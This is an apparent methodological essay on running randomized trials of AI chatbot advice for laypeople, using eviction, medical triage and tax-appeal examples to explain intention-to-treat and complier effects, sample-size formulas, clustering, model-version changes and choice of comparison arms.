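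Developers often try to fill this gap by having a second LLM play the user. Bean and colleagues reran their experiment with GPT-4o playing a patient with no medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Their choices of care also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose correctly or all ten chose incorrectly.

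The simulation also did not show which scenarios people would find hard. On a line relating people's scores to simulated patients' scores, a slope of one would mean that a scenario ten points easier for simulated patients was also ten points easier for people. For naming conditions, the slopes were all close to zero. The intervals around them are wide because there were only ten scenarios, but none comes near one.

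An LLM playing an ignorant patient still writes clear messages and can probably still recognize a good answer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 LLM simulators on the same tasks, in which they played customers dealing with an AI agent for an airline or a shop. The simulators were more cooperative and gave complete information early. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else where people would have objected. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with simulators than with people. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people, so this problem may not go away as models improve.

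### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

The Oxford data come from August to October 2024, and all three models are now several generations old. The cases were invented, and people with real symptoms might try harder than participants earning £2.25, or might be too frightened to think clearly. The scenarios described common conditions, which many people can recognize or look up, so the chatbots may have had less to add than they would for a rare disease.

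It is not yet clear whether the gap has narrowed, because most tests of newer models leave out laypeople. Those tests do suggest that the second step is still a problem. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* describes a comparison of how accurately successive ChatGPT models judged whether a case was an emergency, needed a medical evaluation or was suitable for self-treatment. Accuracy had improved only slightly since GPT-4, and the best model reached 74%.

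*CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 newer models on cases in which the patient reveals the facts in stages. When the right response was to ask for more information before recommending anything, the models did so only 33.5% of the time, even when instructed to be brief, safe and action-oriented. That figure may be a little low, because another LLM sorted each response into a single category and some responses mix several. When Hua and colleagues told ChatGPT-5.5 "I feel dizzy", it asked sensible questions, but only after several paragraphs of advice and warnings. A dizzy user may not read far enough to answer them.

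Experiments with users suggest that these losses can be avoided. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, by Kopka, Wang and colleagues, measured how accurately laypeople judged what care a case needed, before and after getting help. With a high-performing symptom-checker app, their accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. With an LLM, it went from 54.8% to 54.2%. Symptom checkers typically ask a series of questions and end with one recommendation, so the user has less to work out at the first and third steps.

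Medical training may have a similar effect. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those with an LLM identified the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. The students presumably knew which findings to mention and could judge the reply. But their cases differed from the Oxford ones, so training may not explain all of the difference between the two studies.

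A chatbot can also ask more of the questions itself. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, built one at Google that asks for context during the conversation. They had 130 people discuss their own health questions with it and with ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order. People rated the questioning version as more helpful and better tailored to them. The study measured only their opinions, not whether they understood their problems better or made better decisions.

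A trial in Lahore comes closer to testing that. According to Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, it will compare ordinary GPT-4o, one of the models from the Oxford study, with a version that must ask questions first and then set out the possible conditions, their likelihood and the recommended care in a standard format. The trial was recruiting 220 laypeople in July 2026. If the new version does better, the researchers won't know whether the questions or the format made the difference, because they changed both.

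*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a much larger trial that finished in July 2025, enrolled 6,360 people and compared LLM use with ordinary internet search. Veeva's listing of the trial identifies the LLM as DeepSeek. If half the participants were in each arm, the trial was large enough to detect a difference of about four percentage points, which the Oxford study would usually have missed.

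### Recording each step in a field trial

Greiner and Pattanayak could only suggest reasons why the Harvard students' help made no detectable difference to who won. A trial of AI advice should be able to do better, because a chatbot leaves a written record of the conversation. In an eviction trial, researchers could record the following:

| Step | What to record | In which arms |
| --- | --- | --- |
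| Tenant states the facts | Which key facts from the eviction notice and court file appear in the transcript | Chatbot only |
| Model answers | Lawyers' ratings of the advice, and the same model's answer when given all the facts | Chatbot only |
| Tenant picks out the right part | What the tenant thinks she must do, and by when | Both |
| Tenant acts | Whether she filed the right form in time | Both |
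| Court responds | The ruling, and whether she still has her home | Both |

If the model gives a good answer from the full facts but gave a poor one in the conversation, the tenant probably left something out. It is better to take the facts from documents than to interview her beforehand, because she would learn from the interview which facts matter.

Much of this can be done outside a laboratory. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), patients kept a diary of why they consulted an LLM, with a link to or screenshot of the conversation and a summary of what they had discussed with a human doctor. Researchers can also use transcripts to study questions they didn't have at the start. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) reused some of the longest Oxford conversations to assess the models' communication skills. The two raters didn't know which model they were reading or how the participant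 had done. One interpreted a missing reply as a technical fault and the other as hostility, so raters need to agree on rules and practice on a few transcripts first.

Suppose the same share of tenants in each arm keep their homes. If 60% of the chatbot arm filed the form in time and only 45% of the comparison arm did, the chatbot led more tenants to file, but the extra filings didn't visibly help them keep their homes. If 45% filed in both arms, and lawyers rated most of the advice as correct, the problem lies somewhere between getting the advice and filing the form. If 90% filed in both arms, most of these tenants could file on their own, as the Harvard callers perhaps could.

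These explanations rely on comparing whole arms. Comparing tenants within the chatbot arm who got good advice with those who got bad advice would bring back selection bias, since tenants who describe their cases clearly tend to get better advice and may also be better at filling in forms. To test whether missing facts hold tenants back, researchers would have to randomly assign some tenants to a chatbot that asks for those facts.

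Recording the steps can also change them. The Würzburg experiment suggests that people adjust what they write to whoever they think will read it, so tenants who know that researchers will see their conversations may be more careful or more guarded. Asking a tenant when her form is due may also remind her to file it. Researchers can check for this reminder effect by asking a random half of each arm and seeing whether those tenants file on time more often.

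## Defining the treatment and working out how many people are needed

Researchers also need to define exactly what they are giving people, because "an AI chatbot" is too vague a treatment to test. Suppose a court wants to try an eviction assistant, a chatbot that helps tenants answer their landlord's claims. Tenants who neither answer nor appear lose by default, and the court hopes the assistant will reduce these defaults. If it works, other courts will want to copy it, so the researchers should write down what it consists of before the first tenant enrolls.

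| Part of the treatment | What to settle in advance |
| --- | --- |
| Model | Exact version, and settings such as how much its answers vary |
| Instructions | The hidden text that tells the model how to behave, and the legal documents it can consult |
| Interface | Website, app or text messages; links to forms; reminders; memory of earlier conversations |
| Languages | Which ones, and who checks the answers in each |
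| Offer | When it comes, who makes it, the wording and the number of follow-ups |

The model is only one of the parts of the treatment listed in this table. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, a comparison of nutrition advice from five chatbots, treats the product users see, rather than the underlying model, as the thing being tested. In the eviction trial, if the assistant also links to the court's answer form and texts tenants before the deadline, a drop in defaults might be due to the link or the text rather than the advice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, suggests giving the comparison arm the same interface with the AI switched off, which suits researchers who want to isolate the effect of the advice. A court deciding whether to adopt the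 whole package can test it as a whole, as long as it doesn't then attribute the result to the model.

Evaluators need to check the assistant separately in each language, because it may explain a deadline well in English but garble it in Haitian Creole. Adding Spanish halfway through the study would change both the treatment and who can use it.

An LLM can also give different answers to the same question. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends fixing the settings that control this variation and running each test case several times. Tenants will get varying answers too, so researchers needn't remove the variation from a field trial. But they should find out beforehand how often the assistant gets a deadline wrong.

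### If the model changes during the trial

An eviction trial may enroll tenants for a year, and few chatbots stay the same for that long. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run trials of how LLMs affect human performance. One described a cybersecurity study in which a model began refusing more requests after an update that left its name unchanged. The researchers could no longer access the earlier version.

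*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the effect of such changes on a different task, grading essays. All five version changes it examined shifted how harshly the models graded, by more than chance would explain and in no consistent direction. During the study, the provider restricted access to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers noticed within hours because they were regularly checking the models with randomness set to zero. Researchers running an eviction trial could run a similar check by sending the assistant the same 20 questions every morning.

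The simplest way to keep the AI model from changing during a trial is to lock its version, preferably with a written promise from the provider to keep that version available until the trial ends. Researchers can also run an open-weight model on their own computers, where nobody else can update it.

Some parts of the treatment should change during the evaluation so that the assistant doesn't, for instance, recommend last year's form. For example, *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026) tested a system that finds medical trials for patients. In the live test, the researchers updated the list of trials every week and recorded the code, prompts, model and settings. They recommend treating any substantive change as a new version that needs fresh checks before clinical use.

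If an update is unavoidable, the researchers should switch every tenant on the same day and keep assigning new tenants to both arms. The periods before and after the switch then work as two smaller trials, each with a fair comparison between the arms. Comparing the two periods would be less reliable, since the court's caseload may have changed as well. To find out whether the new version is better, the researchers would have to assign tenants to the two versions at random.

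They could also test whatever version of ChatGPT is current. That is a reasonable treatment, and probably closer to what tenants would use. But the result would be an average over several models, some of which may no longer be available when people read the study.

### When to make the offer

The timing of the offer determines which cases the researchers must count. If tenants first hear of the assistant at the courthouse on the day of the hearing, it can't prevent defaults, because the tenants who default aren't there. An offer that arrives with the court papers could prevent defaults, but the researchers must then follow every tenant from that day on, including those who never come to court.

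Greiner and Pattanayak found that many earlier studies of lawyers had counted only cases that reached a hearing. This can badly distort the results when help affects which cases get that far. Suppose that 60 of every 100 tenants without the assistant attend their hearings and 30 keep their homes. With the assistant, 75 attend, but the extra 15 have weak cases and only three of them keep their homes. The success rate then falls from 50% to 44% among tenants who attend hearings, even though it rises from 30% to 33% among all tenants.

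Tenants whom the researchers assign to the offer but never reach also stay in the offer arm, because a court that adopted the assistant would fail to reach some tenants too.

### The offer and its use

Researchers can randomly assign who is offered the assistant, but they can't force tenants to accept the offer or stop those in the comparison arm from opening ChatGPT at home. The trial therefore directly estimates the effect of the offer, by comparing outcomes for everyone who was offered the assistant with outcomes for everyone who wasn't. Trial reports usually call this the intention-to-treat effect.

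Greiner and Pattanayak reply to the critics who cared only about the use of a lawyer that the offer is what a legal-aid office controls. They imagine that only 3% of people accept an office's offers. Those few might do very well, but the office would still spend most of its effort on people it doesn't help. If instead 98% of the people it turned away found a lawyer elsewhere, its offers would hardly be needed.

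This argument is convincing for a court. But a tenant deciding whether to spend an evening with a chatbot wants to know the effect of using it. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends reporting both effects, with the effect of the offer as the main result.

### Why researchers can't just remove the non-users

Comparing the tenants who used the assistant with tenants in the comparison arm who used no chatbot is a flawed way to estimate the effect of use, because it leaves the persistent "Go-Getters" in the first group but removes them from the second.

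An invented example shows the size of the problem. Each arm has 1,000 tenants, and chatbots have no effect on anyone.

| Kind of tenant | Number in each arm | Number who default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses a chatbot with or without the offer (Go-Getter) | 150 | 30 |
| Uses a chatbot only if offered one | 450 | 180 |
| Uses no chatbot either way | 400 | 190 |
| All | 1,000 | 400 |

In the offer arm, the first two kinds of tenant use a chatbot, and 210 of those 600 default (35%). In the comparison arm, the last two kinds don't use one, and 370 of those 850 default (43.5%). Comparing these two groups makes a useless chatbot appear to cut defaults by 8.5 percentage points. Even if the researchers keep the whole comparison arm and remove only the tenants who ignored the offer, the chatbot still appears to cut defaults by five points, from 40% to 35%. Comparing the full arms correctly shows no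 effect, with 40% defaulting in each.

A fair comparison would include only the tenants in each arm who would use a chatbot if offered one and not otherwise. But nobody can pick these tenants out. In the offer arm, they look just like Go-Getters who accept the offer, and in the comparison arm, they look just like tenants who would never use a chatbot. Greiner and Pattanayak tried to use the information they had collected, such as education and marital status, to predict which claimants with an offer were Go-Getters. This didn't work well, probably because such details are only weakly related to how energetic or articulate someone is.

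### Estimating the effect of use

Fortunately, the average effect of use can be worked out without identifying anyone. In the table, the first and third kinds of tenant do the same thing in both arms, so the offer shouldn't change their results. Any difference between the arms must come from the 45% who use a chatbot only because of the offer. If the offer cuts defaults by 6.75 points overall, use must have cut them by 6.75 / 0.45 = 15 points among these tenants. In general:

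*effect of use = effect of the offer / (uptake with the offer − uptake without it)*

Statisticians call the result the complier average causal effect. It measures the effect only on people who use a chatbot because of the offer, not on people who would use one without the offer or people who wouldn't use one either way.

The formula depends on assumptions besides random assignment. The offer must affect results only by getting people to use the chatbot. If the letter offering the chatbot also reminded tenants of their deadline, and the reminder alone cut defaults by two points, the effect of the offer would be 8.75 points and the formula would give 19 points instead of 15. One person's offer also must not change another person's result.

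There must be no "defiers", people who would use a chatbot only if nobody offered them one. Collins warns in *Threats to the integrity of the experiment* that defiers can make the true effect impossible to estimate. They are probably rare here, though an official-looking offer could put off a tenant who distrusts the court and would otherwise have tried ChatGPT.

The formula also assumes that help is the same whether or not it came from the trial. If the eviction assistant is better than ChatGPT, Go-Getters also benefit from the offer by getting a better tool, and the formula wrongly counts their gain as a gain for the tenants who would otherwise have used nothing.

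Researchers also have to decide what counts as use, and it is safer to count any use. Suppose they count only tenants who finish a full conversation, which reduces the difference in uptake from 45 points to 30. If tenants who asked one quick question also benefited, the formula will overstate the effect, giving 22.5 points.

### What the formula gives for the Harvard trial

In the Harvard trial, claimants offered a representative won 4.7 percentage points more often. About 90% of them had one, compared with about 39% of the others, so the effect of having a representative would be 0.047 / (0.90 − 0.39), or about 9 percentage points.

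But the 39% is uncertain because some claimants withdrew or never had a hearing, and the state agency couldn't say whether they had a representative. Greiner and Pattanayak think 39% is the likely figure, but it could have been as high as 60%. The effect would then be 0.047 / (0.90 − 0.60), or about 16 points. The true effect of the offer might also have been anywhere from −6 to 16 points. Dividing that range in the same way gives −12 to 31 points if the figure is 39%, and −20 to 53 points if it is 60%.

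Greiner and Pattanayak used a more elaborate statistical model that needs some weaker assumptions. With the lower figure, it gave a range of −14 to 23 points. When they assumed instead that everyone who withdrew had a representative, the range became −40 to 10 points, which excludes the simple formula's 16. The answer depends heavily on the method and on facts nobody recorded, so they drew no firm conclusion about whether having a representative helped people win. They were more confident about delay, because having a representative lengthened the wait in the model under either assumption.

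A trial of AI advice can avoid part of this problem by asking everyone in both arms, including those who drop their cases, which tools they used.

### How many people the trial needs

The smaller the difference a trial is looking for, the more people it needs. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is as large as they expect. They also usually use a two-sided test at the 5% level. If the offer does nothing, such a test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding an effect, and it can detect harm as well as benefit. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as losing by default, the number needed in each arm is approximately:

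*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of tenants who default in the two arms. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

Suppose 40% of tenants in the comparison arm lose by default, and using the eviction assistant cuts a tenant's risk by 15 percentage points. If everyone in the offer arm used it and nobody else did, 25% of the offer arm would lose by default. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.1875) / 0.0225, or about 149 people per arm.

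Now suppose 60% of the offer arm use the assistant, and 15% of the comparison arm find something equally good. The effect of the offer shrinks to 0.45 × 15 = 6.75 points, so the offer arm's rate is 33.25%. The trial needs about 795 people per arm, more than five times as many as before, even though the assistant is just as good.

| Uptake in offer arm | Uptake in comparison arm | Effect of the offer | People needed per arm |
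| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 15 points | 149 |
| 80% | 15% | 9.75 points | 372 |
| 60% | 0% | 9 points | 439 |
| 60% | 15% | 6.75 points | 795 |
| 60% | 30% | 4.5 points | 1,816 |
| 30% | 15% | 2.25 points | 7,356 |

The Harvard trial had 207 claimants altogether. By the same formula, it would have needed about 1,200 per arm to detect an increase in the win rate from 72% to 77%.

The World Bank's *Power Calculations 101*, by the economist David McKenzie, gives the rule of thumb that the number of people needed is proportional to one over the square of the difference in uptake between the treatment and control groups. If the difference is 50 percentage points, the study needs four times as many people as it would with perfect uptake. If it is 10 points, the study needs 100 times as many.

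Anyone can open a free chatbot, so researchers who want to study ordinary ChatGPT can't withhold it. They can instead run an encouragement design, in which they give a random half of the participants a reason to use it, such as a short lesson or a paid subscription. The analysis is the same as for any other offer. But a lesson that persuades only one person in ten produces a 10-point difference in uptake, so the trial needs 100 times as many participants as it would if the lesson persuaded everyone, and very few researchers can afford that.

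McKenzie later found that the rule can be too pessimistic. In the World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*, he describes a trial of financial education that only 0.8% of people took up. Using figures based on that trial, he calculated that cutting uptake from 100% to 50% would reduce power from 99.7% to 64.7% if the people who took part benefited no more than others would have, but only to 90.4% if they were exactly the half who would benefit most. At 5% uptake, power was very low either way.

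It is hard to know whether tenants would sort themselves like this. A tenant with a good defense may be more eager to use the assistant, but one who doesn't realize she has to answer the court papers may be the least likely to look for help, even though she has the most to gain. Planning with the ordinary rule is therefore safer.

Raising uptake is usually cheaper than adding people. In the table, raising use of the assistant in the offer arm from 60% to 80% cuts the number of people needed by more than half. Collins suggests making the help easy to get and perhaps paying people a little to try it, though not enough to change their outcomes. Follow-up messages also help, but if they mention the deadline, they may prevent defaults by themselves.

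McKenzie also suggests advertising the help first and then choosing randomly among those who apply. Uptake would be high, but the result would apply only to applicants, who, like the Harvard callers, may be the people who least need help.

Researchers can also reduce the number of people they need by adjusting for facts recorded before assignment, such as the size of the debt. If these facts explain 20% of the variation in defaults, adjusting for them cuts the required number by about 20%, from 795 to 636 per arm. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) uses an LLM to predict each participant's outcome from such facts, then adjusts for the prediction. Poor predictions don't bias the estimate, but they won't reduce the required number by much.

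### Randomizing people or places

A computer can assign tenants individually or by courthouse. Individual assignment needs fewer people, but tenants may pass the assistant's advice on to others in their building, and a clerk who learns something from one tenant's well-prepared form may tell the next tenant. Researchers call it interference when the help one person gets changes another person's outcome. If the comparison arm gets some of the benefit secondhand, the assistant will look less useful than it is.

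Assigning whole courthouses keeps most of the sharing inside one arm. The cost is that tenants at the same courthouse have the same judges and procedures, so their results tend to be alike, and each extra tenant adds less information. To allow for this, researchers multiply the sample size by:

*1 + (m − 1) × ρ*

Here m is the number of tenants per courthouse, and ρ, the intra-cluster correlation, measures how similar results are among tenants at the same courthouse. With 50 tenants per courthouse and a correlation of 0.02, the multiplier is 1.98, and the trial needs about 1,570 tenants per arm, from 32 courthouses. With a correlation of 0.05, it needs about 2,740 per arm, from 55 courthouses. Even with a correlation of 0.02, enrolling more tenants at each courthouse cannot bring the number of courthouses below 16 per arm.

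Few researchers can recruit that many courts, so the best compromise for most eviction trials is probably to assign tenants individually but keep everyone from the same household or building in the same group.

Even when people are assigned individually, the groups can differ by chance. In the Harvard trial, 60% of claimants with an offer were men, compared with 46% of the others. Greiner and Pattanayak checked in several ways whether this imbalance changed their conclusions and found that it didn't. Researchers can prevent such imbalances by randomizing in small blocks. For example, a computer could pick two of every four Spanish-speaking tenants at one courthouse to receive the offer. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends this for trials with fewer than 500 people. It is also better to keep the chance of an offer constant, because varying it makes the estimate less precise. In the Harvard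 trial, the chance had to vary with the time of year because of the students' schedules.

### Testing for chance

The most transparent way to analyze a trial is the permutation test, which Greiner and Pattanayak used when they reran their lottery on a computer. Suppose a trial has six tenants, and the three who received an offer avoid default while the other three don't. If the offer made no difference, the same three would have avoided default whoever received it. There are 20 ways to choose which three tenants get the offer, and two of them give a split this extreme, one in favor of the offer and one against it. The probability of a result at least this extreme by chance, called the p-value, is therefore 2/20, or 0.10.

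A real trial has too many possible assignments to list, so a computer tries a large random sample of them. It must draw them the same way the researchers made the original assignment. If they assigned courthouses, it must reshuffle courthouses and not individual tenants.

The p-value for the Harvard win rates was 0.51. Greiner and Pattanayak first counted only simulated gaps in the offer's favor, which gave about 0.26, but reviewers persuaded them to count gaps in both directions. The reviewers were right, because an offer of help can do harm. The test does not use what researchers know about each person and, for yes-or-no outcomes, gives no range of plausible effects, so trial reports also need a confidence interval.

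### Fixing the analysis in advance

The more outcomes researchers test, the more likely they are to find an apparent effect by chance. If the assistant has no effect and they test 12 independent outcomes at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. One remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which here means accepting only p-values below about 0.004.

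It is better to choose one primary outcome and preregister the trial, which means publishing the plan before enrollment begins. The eviction trial's plan would name defaults as the primary outcome and state the sample size, any subgroups, what counts as use, and what happens if the model changes. *Principles and Guidelines* notes that testing whether an effect differs between groups takes roughly four times as many people as testing the overall effect. The eviction trial would need about 3,200 people per arm for this, so any subgroup results from 795 per arm should be treated as ideas for the next trial.

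*Principles and Guidelines* also recommends a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI, with exceptions for replications and very large preregistered trials. This would increase the eviction trial's sample size from 795 to about 1,350 people per arm. The stricter threshold makes sense for researchers who plan to test many outcomes. For one preregistered outcome and a cheap assistant, 0.05 seems reasonable, because missing a real benefit would also be harmful.

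### Reporting that a large effect is unlikely

Suppose the eviction trial enrolls 795 people per arm, and 39% of the offer arm default, compared with 40% of the comparison arm. The 95% interval runs from 5.8 percentage points fewer defaults to 3.8 points more. The researchers can say that the offer probably didn't cut defaults by the 6.75 points they had planned for. But it may have cut them by three or four points, or slightly increased them, so the researchers shouldn't report that the assistant "doesn't work".

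Greiner and Pattanayak did something similar for the Harvard trial. They simulated 10,000 trials for each of several possible true effects and counted how often the gap between the arms was as small as the one they had seen. This happened in about 40% of the simulated trials when the true increase was 5 points, about 20% when it was 10 points, and about 5% when it was 15 points. They describe the 20% as odds of four to one against an increase of 10 points or more. Strictly, it is the chance of seeing such a small gap if the true increase were 10 points, not the chance that the true increase is that large.

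They also warn against the common practice of calculating a trial's power after it has ended. Power is the chance that a future trial will detect an effect, so once the results are in, the interval around the estimate is more informative. Readers who hope the help works tend to look only at the favorable end of that interval. Greiner and Pattanayak point out that, on their preferred estimate, a 6-point fall in the win rate was about as plausible as a 9-point rise.

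To show that an offer makes almost no difference, researchers need an equivalence test. They decide beforehand the smallest effect that would matter, then test whether the true effect is smaller than that in either direction. If the court would ignore any change of less than three percentage points, the eviction trial would need nearly 4,600 people per arm to have an 80% chance of ruling out larger effects when the assistant has no effect.

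## Choosing what the AI is compared with

A trial's result depends on the comparison arm as much as on the AI. Suppose researchers tested the eviction assistant alongside several alternatives, all starting when the landlord's court papers arrive, and found these (invented) default rates:

| What tenants get | Share who default |
| --- | --- |
| No contact from the researchers | 40% |
| A good leaflet | 31% |
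| The eviction assistant | 29% |
| An hour with a trained adviser | 25% |

The assistant cuts defaults by 11 percentage points compared with no contact, but by only two compared with the leaflet, and defaults are four points higher with it than with the adviser. A company selling the assistant would probably quote the 11-point figure. A court that could post a leaflet for the price of a stamp should care more about the two-point figure, but detecting a difference that small takes about 8,200 people per arm by the usual formula, compared with about 290 for the 11-point difference.

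### A comparison arm that already has AI

Researchers can no longer assume that a control group left alone will have no AI advice. For its paper *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, the British law reform charity JUSTICE worked with the Administrative Fairness Lab to survey 3,287 people between December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26% among those aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64.

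This is close to the 15% uptake assumed for the comparison arm in the eviction trial's sample-size calculation, which nearly doubled the number of people needed. The real figure could be lower, because JUSTICE recruited its sample through Prolific, a paid-survey website whose users may be more comfortable with technology than the average tenant. It could also be higher, because people who volunteer for a trial of an AI assistant are probably keener on chatbots than most, and chatbot use may have grown since the survey.

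Only 6% of chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone. On average, chatbot users drew on 3.7 sources, such as relatives, search engines and government websites, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. So if researchers give the comparison arm nothing, its members will still find their own help, from chatbots and elsewhere, and the trial will test whether the assistant improves on that help. If the trial finds no difference, AI advice may still be useful, but the assistant may be no better than the free version of ChatGPT. The measured benefit of an unchanged assistant could also shrink from one year to the next as more of the comparison arm turns to chatbots.

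It is better to let people in the comparison arm do what they normally would than to ask them to avoid AI, because no court could adopt that as a policy.

Where an institution already offers some help, researchers can keep that help in both arms and add the AI to one. *Reducing Frictions in Access to Childcare* describes such a trial among about 2,000 families on the waiting list for public pre-kindergarten in New Haven, Connecticut. Every family gets the school district's standard outreach, and a random half also get an AI support system that includes a bilingual chatbot. The researchers will check whether the children enroll in the district's schools. This design suits a district that plans to keep its outreach, but it can't show whether the AI system could replace that outreach.

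### Letters and leaflets

A plain letter can have a large effect. Greiner and Matthews (2015), in *The Problem of Default, Part I*, studied people whom creditors had sued in the Boston Municipal Court, many of whom would normally have lost by default. They randomly assigned these defendants to one of two kinds of mailing or to no contact. Both kinds roughly doubled the share of defendants who took part in their cases, and Greiner and Matthews found no difference between the two.

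A letter offering a court's new AI assistant might double participation even if nobody opened the chatbot. To test for this, the court would need a third group that gets a letter with the same deadline and instructions but no offer of the chatbot.

That letter has to be good, because almost any chatbot would look useful next to a page of dense legal text. A good leaflet can take a lot of work. Greiner, Jiménez and Lupica registered a trial of self-help materials for people with money problems (*Financial Distress Research Project*, 2017). To prepare the materials, the researchers watched court sessions, interviewed people with debt cases in three states and ran focus groups, according to Greiner's slides, *Thinking Like a Non Lawyer* (2024). They also drew on research in public health, education and psychology. One result was a set of simple cartoons showing where the judge, the creditor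 and the defendant sit. The Boston Fed's *Engaging Financially Distressed Consumers* explains that newcomers generally can't tell which details of a photograph matter, so a crude drawing is easier to learn from.

A recent trial in Texas compared a chatbot with written help of this kind. Homeowners there can try to lower their property tax by appealing against the official valuation of their home. Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026), in *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, recruited 645 households in Dallas County and gave them all a website with information about their property, filing instructions and evidence for an appeal. Half also got a chatbot on the website, and 78% of those started a conversation with it. In the website-only group, 41.4% filed an appeal without hiring an agent, compared with 50.5% in the chatbot group.

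The difference of 9.1 percentage points has a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 17 points. It is a gain over good written guidance, so it is more impressive than the same gain over no help. In *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, Holz and colleagues conclude from the conversations and the visitors' clicks that the chatbot mainly helped people weigh information they already had, for example when deciding which similar houses nearby would best support an appeal. A leaflet can explain that such evidence matters, but it can't help someone choose from a particular set of houses. However, the main outcome was filing an appeal, and some of the extra appeals may have failed.

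The paper also notes that the gain is nearly double the five points from a step-by-step guide that researchers mailed in an earlier experiment (Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner, *My Taxes Are Too Darn High*, 2025). This doesn't show that a chatbot is twice as good as a guide, because the two experiments involved different households in different years, and the chatbot's nine points came on top of written instructions. Five points is also well inside the interval around the chatbot's estimate.

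The way Holz and colleagues found their participants is worth copying. According to Holz's *Artificial Intelligence and Tax Behavior* (2026), the trial's public registration, they planned to mail postcards with a link to the website to 45,200 households and send nothing to another 16,274. A computer decided in advance which version of the website each household would see. Counting only the people who visited is fair here, although removing non-users usually isn't, because a household had to decide whether to visit before it could see whether there was a chatbot. (The postcards must look the same in both arms for this to work.)

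Researchers can use the households without a postcard to test whether the whole package increases appeals in the county. But the 645 participants were about 1.4% of those due to get a postcard. Even if the website had raised their filing rate by 20 points, the rate for everyone who got a postcard would have risen by about 0.3 points, which would be hard to detect even in a trial this large.

### Separating information from advice

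A chatbot may change what people do by telling them facts or by recommending an action. Researchers can separate these effects with a factorial design, in which they assign facts and recommendations independently, so that some people get only facts, some only a recommendation, some both and some neither.

Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, used this design to study how people respond to inflation. In July 2026, they surveyed about 4,000 Americans. One group learned the recent inflation rate. Another talked with an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. A third got both, and a fourth got neither.

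Hypothetical results show why all four arms are useful. Suppose people had overestimated inflation, so the information lowers their expectations by one percentage point.

| | Expected inflation | Planned monthly spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 4% | $3,000 |
| Information only | 3% | $2,970 |
| AI conversation only | 4% | $2,900 |
| Both | 3% | $2,900 |

A trial with only the first and last arms would find that people planned to spend $100 less, without showing why. With all four, we can see that the conversation cut spending by $100 on its own. We can also see that the information cut spending by $30 among people who hadn't talked to the AI and by nothing among those who had. The difference between those two responses is called the interaction:

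*interaction = (both − conversation only) − (information only − neither)*

Here it is 0 − (−$30), or $30. The conversation has broken the link between what people expect and what they plan to spend.

Gorodnichenko and Heil found that the AI's advice changed how people's expectations affected their planned and actual spending. Most people asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally told them to cut back. Yet the conversation hardly changed how uncertain they were about inflation or how well they understood economic concepts. People can apparently follow a chatbot's recommendation without learning much about the subject, so a test of their knowledge would have missed the main effect.

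A factorial design needs about four times as many people to detect an interaction as to detect an average effect of the same size. The same is true of detecting a difference between subgroups.

The design also leaves open how much of the conversation's effect came from the advice. People who spend five minutes thinking about their budget may decide to cut back, with or without a chatbot. To test this, researchers can give the comparison arm a conversation without advice. A UK trial used chats about hobbies, which control for the time people spend and the novelty of talking to an AI. In a trial about money, the chatbot should instead ask about the person's budget but recommend nothing. Some people would ask it for advice anyway, so researchers would have to decide how it should decline.

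### Human advisers

When researchers compare a chatbot with a human adviser, they usually want to know whether it could replace the adviser. Since the chatbot is much cheaper, it doesn't have to be better. Researchers can run a non-inferiority trial, in which they decide beforehand how much worse a result they would accept and then test whether the chatbot is worse by more than that. Suppose 25% of tenants default with an adviser, and the court would accept up to 30% with the chatbot. If the two are equally good, the trial needs about 1,180 people per arm to have an 80% chance of ruling out a default rate more than five percentage points higher with the chatbot.

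A chatbot can also pass this test because the adviser doesn't help. In the Massachusetts Housing Court trial, full and limited legal help led to similar results. If a chatbot had matched them, it might have been as good as a lawyer, or none of the three might have made a difference. Researchers can tell these possibilities apart only if they include an arm with neither an adviser nor a chatbot.

The adviser should also be someone people could realistically see. In the JUSTICE survey, 33.9% of the chatbot users had also sought advice from a solicitor, so a lawyer was not part of most users' usual help. People in the comparison arm may also use AI even if they have an adviser. Some people in the survey used a chatbot to check up on their lawyers, and one pasted in a lawyer's email and asked for a version in "normal person language".

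### Helpers who use AI

Much AI advice may eventually reach laypeople through a helper, such as a caseworker at a charity. When it does, researchers should compare helpers who have the AI with helpers who don't.

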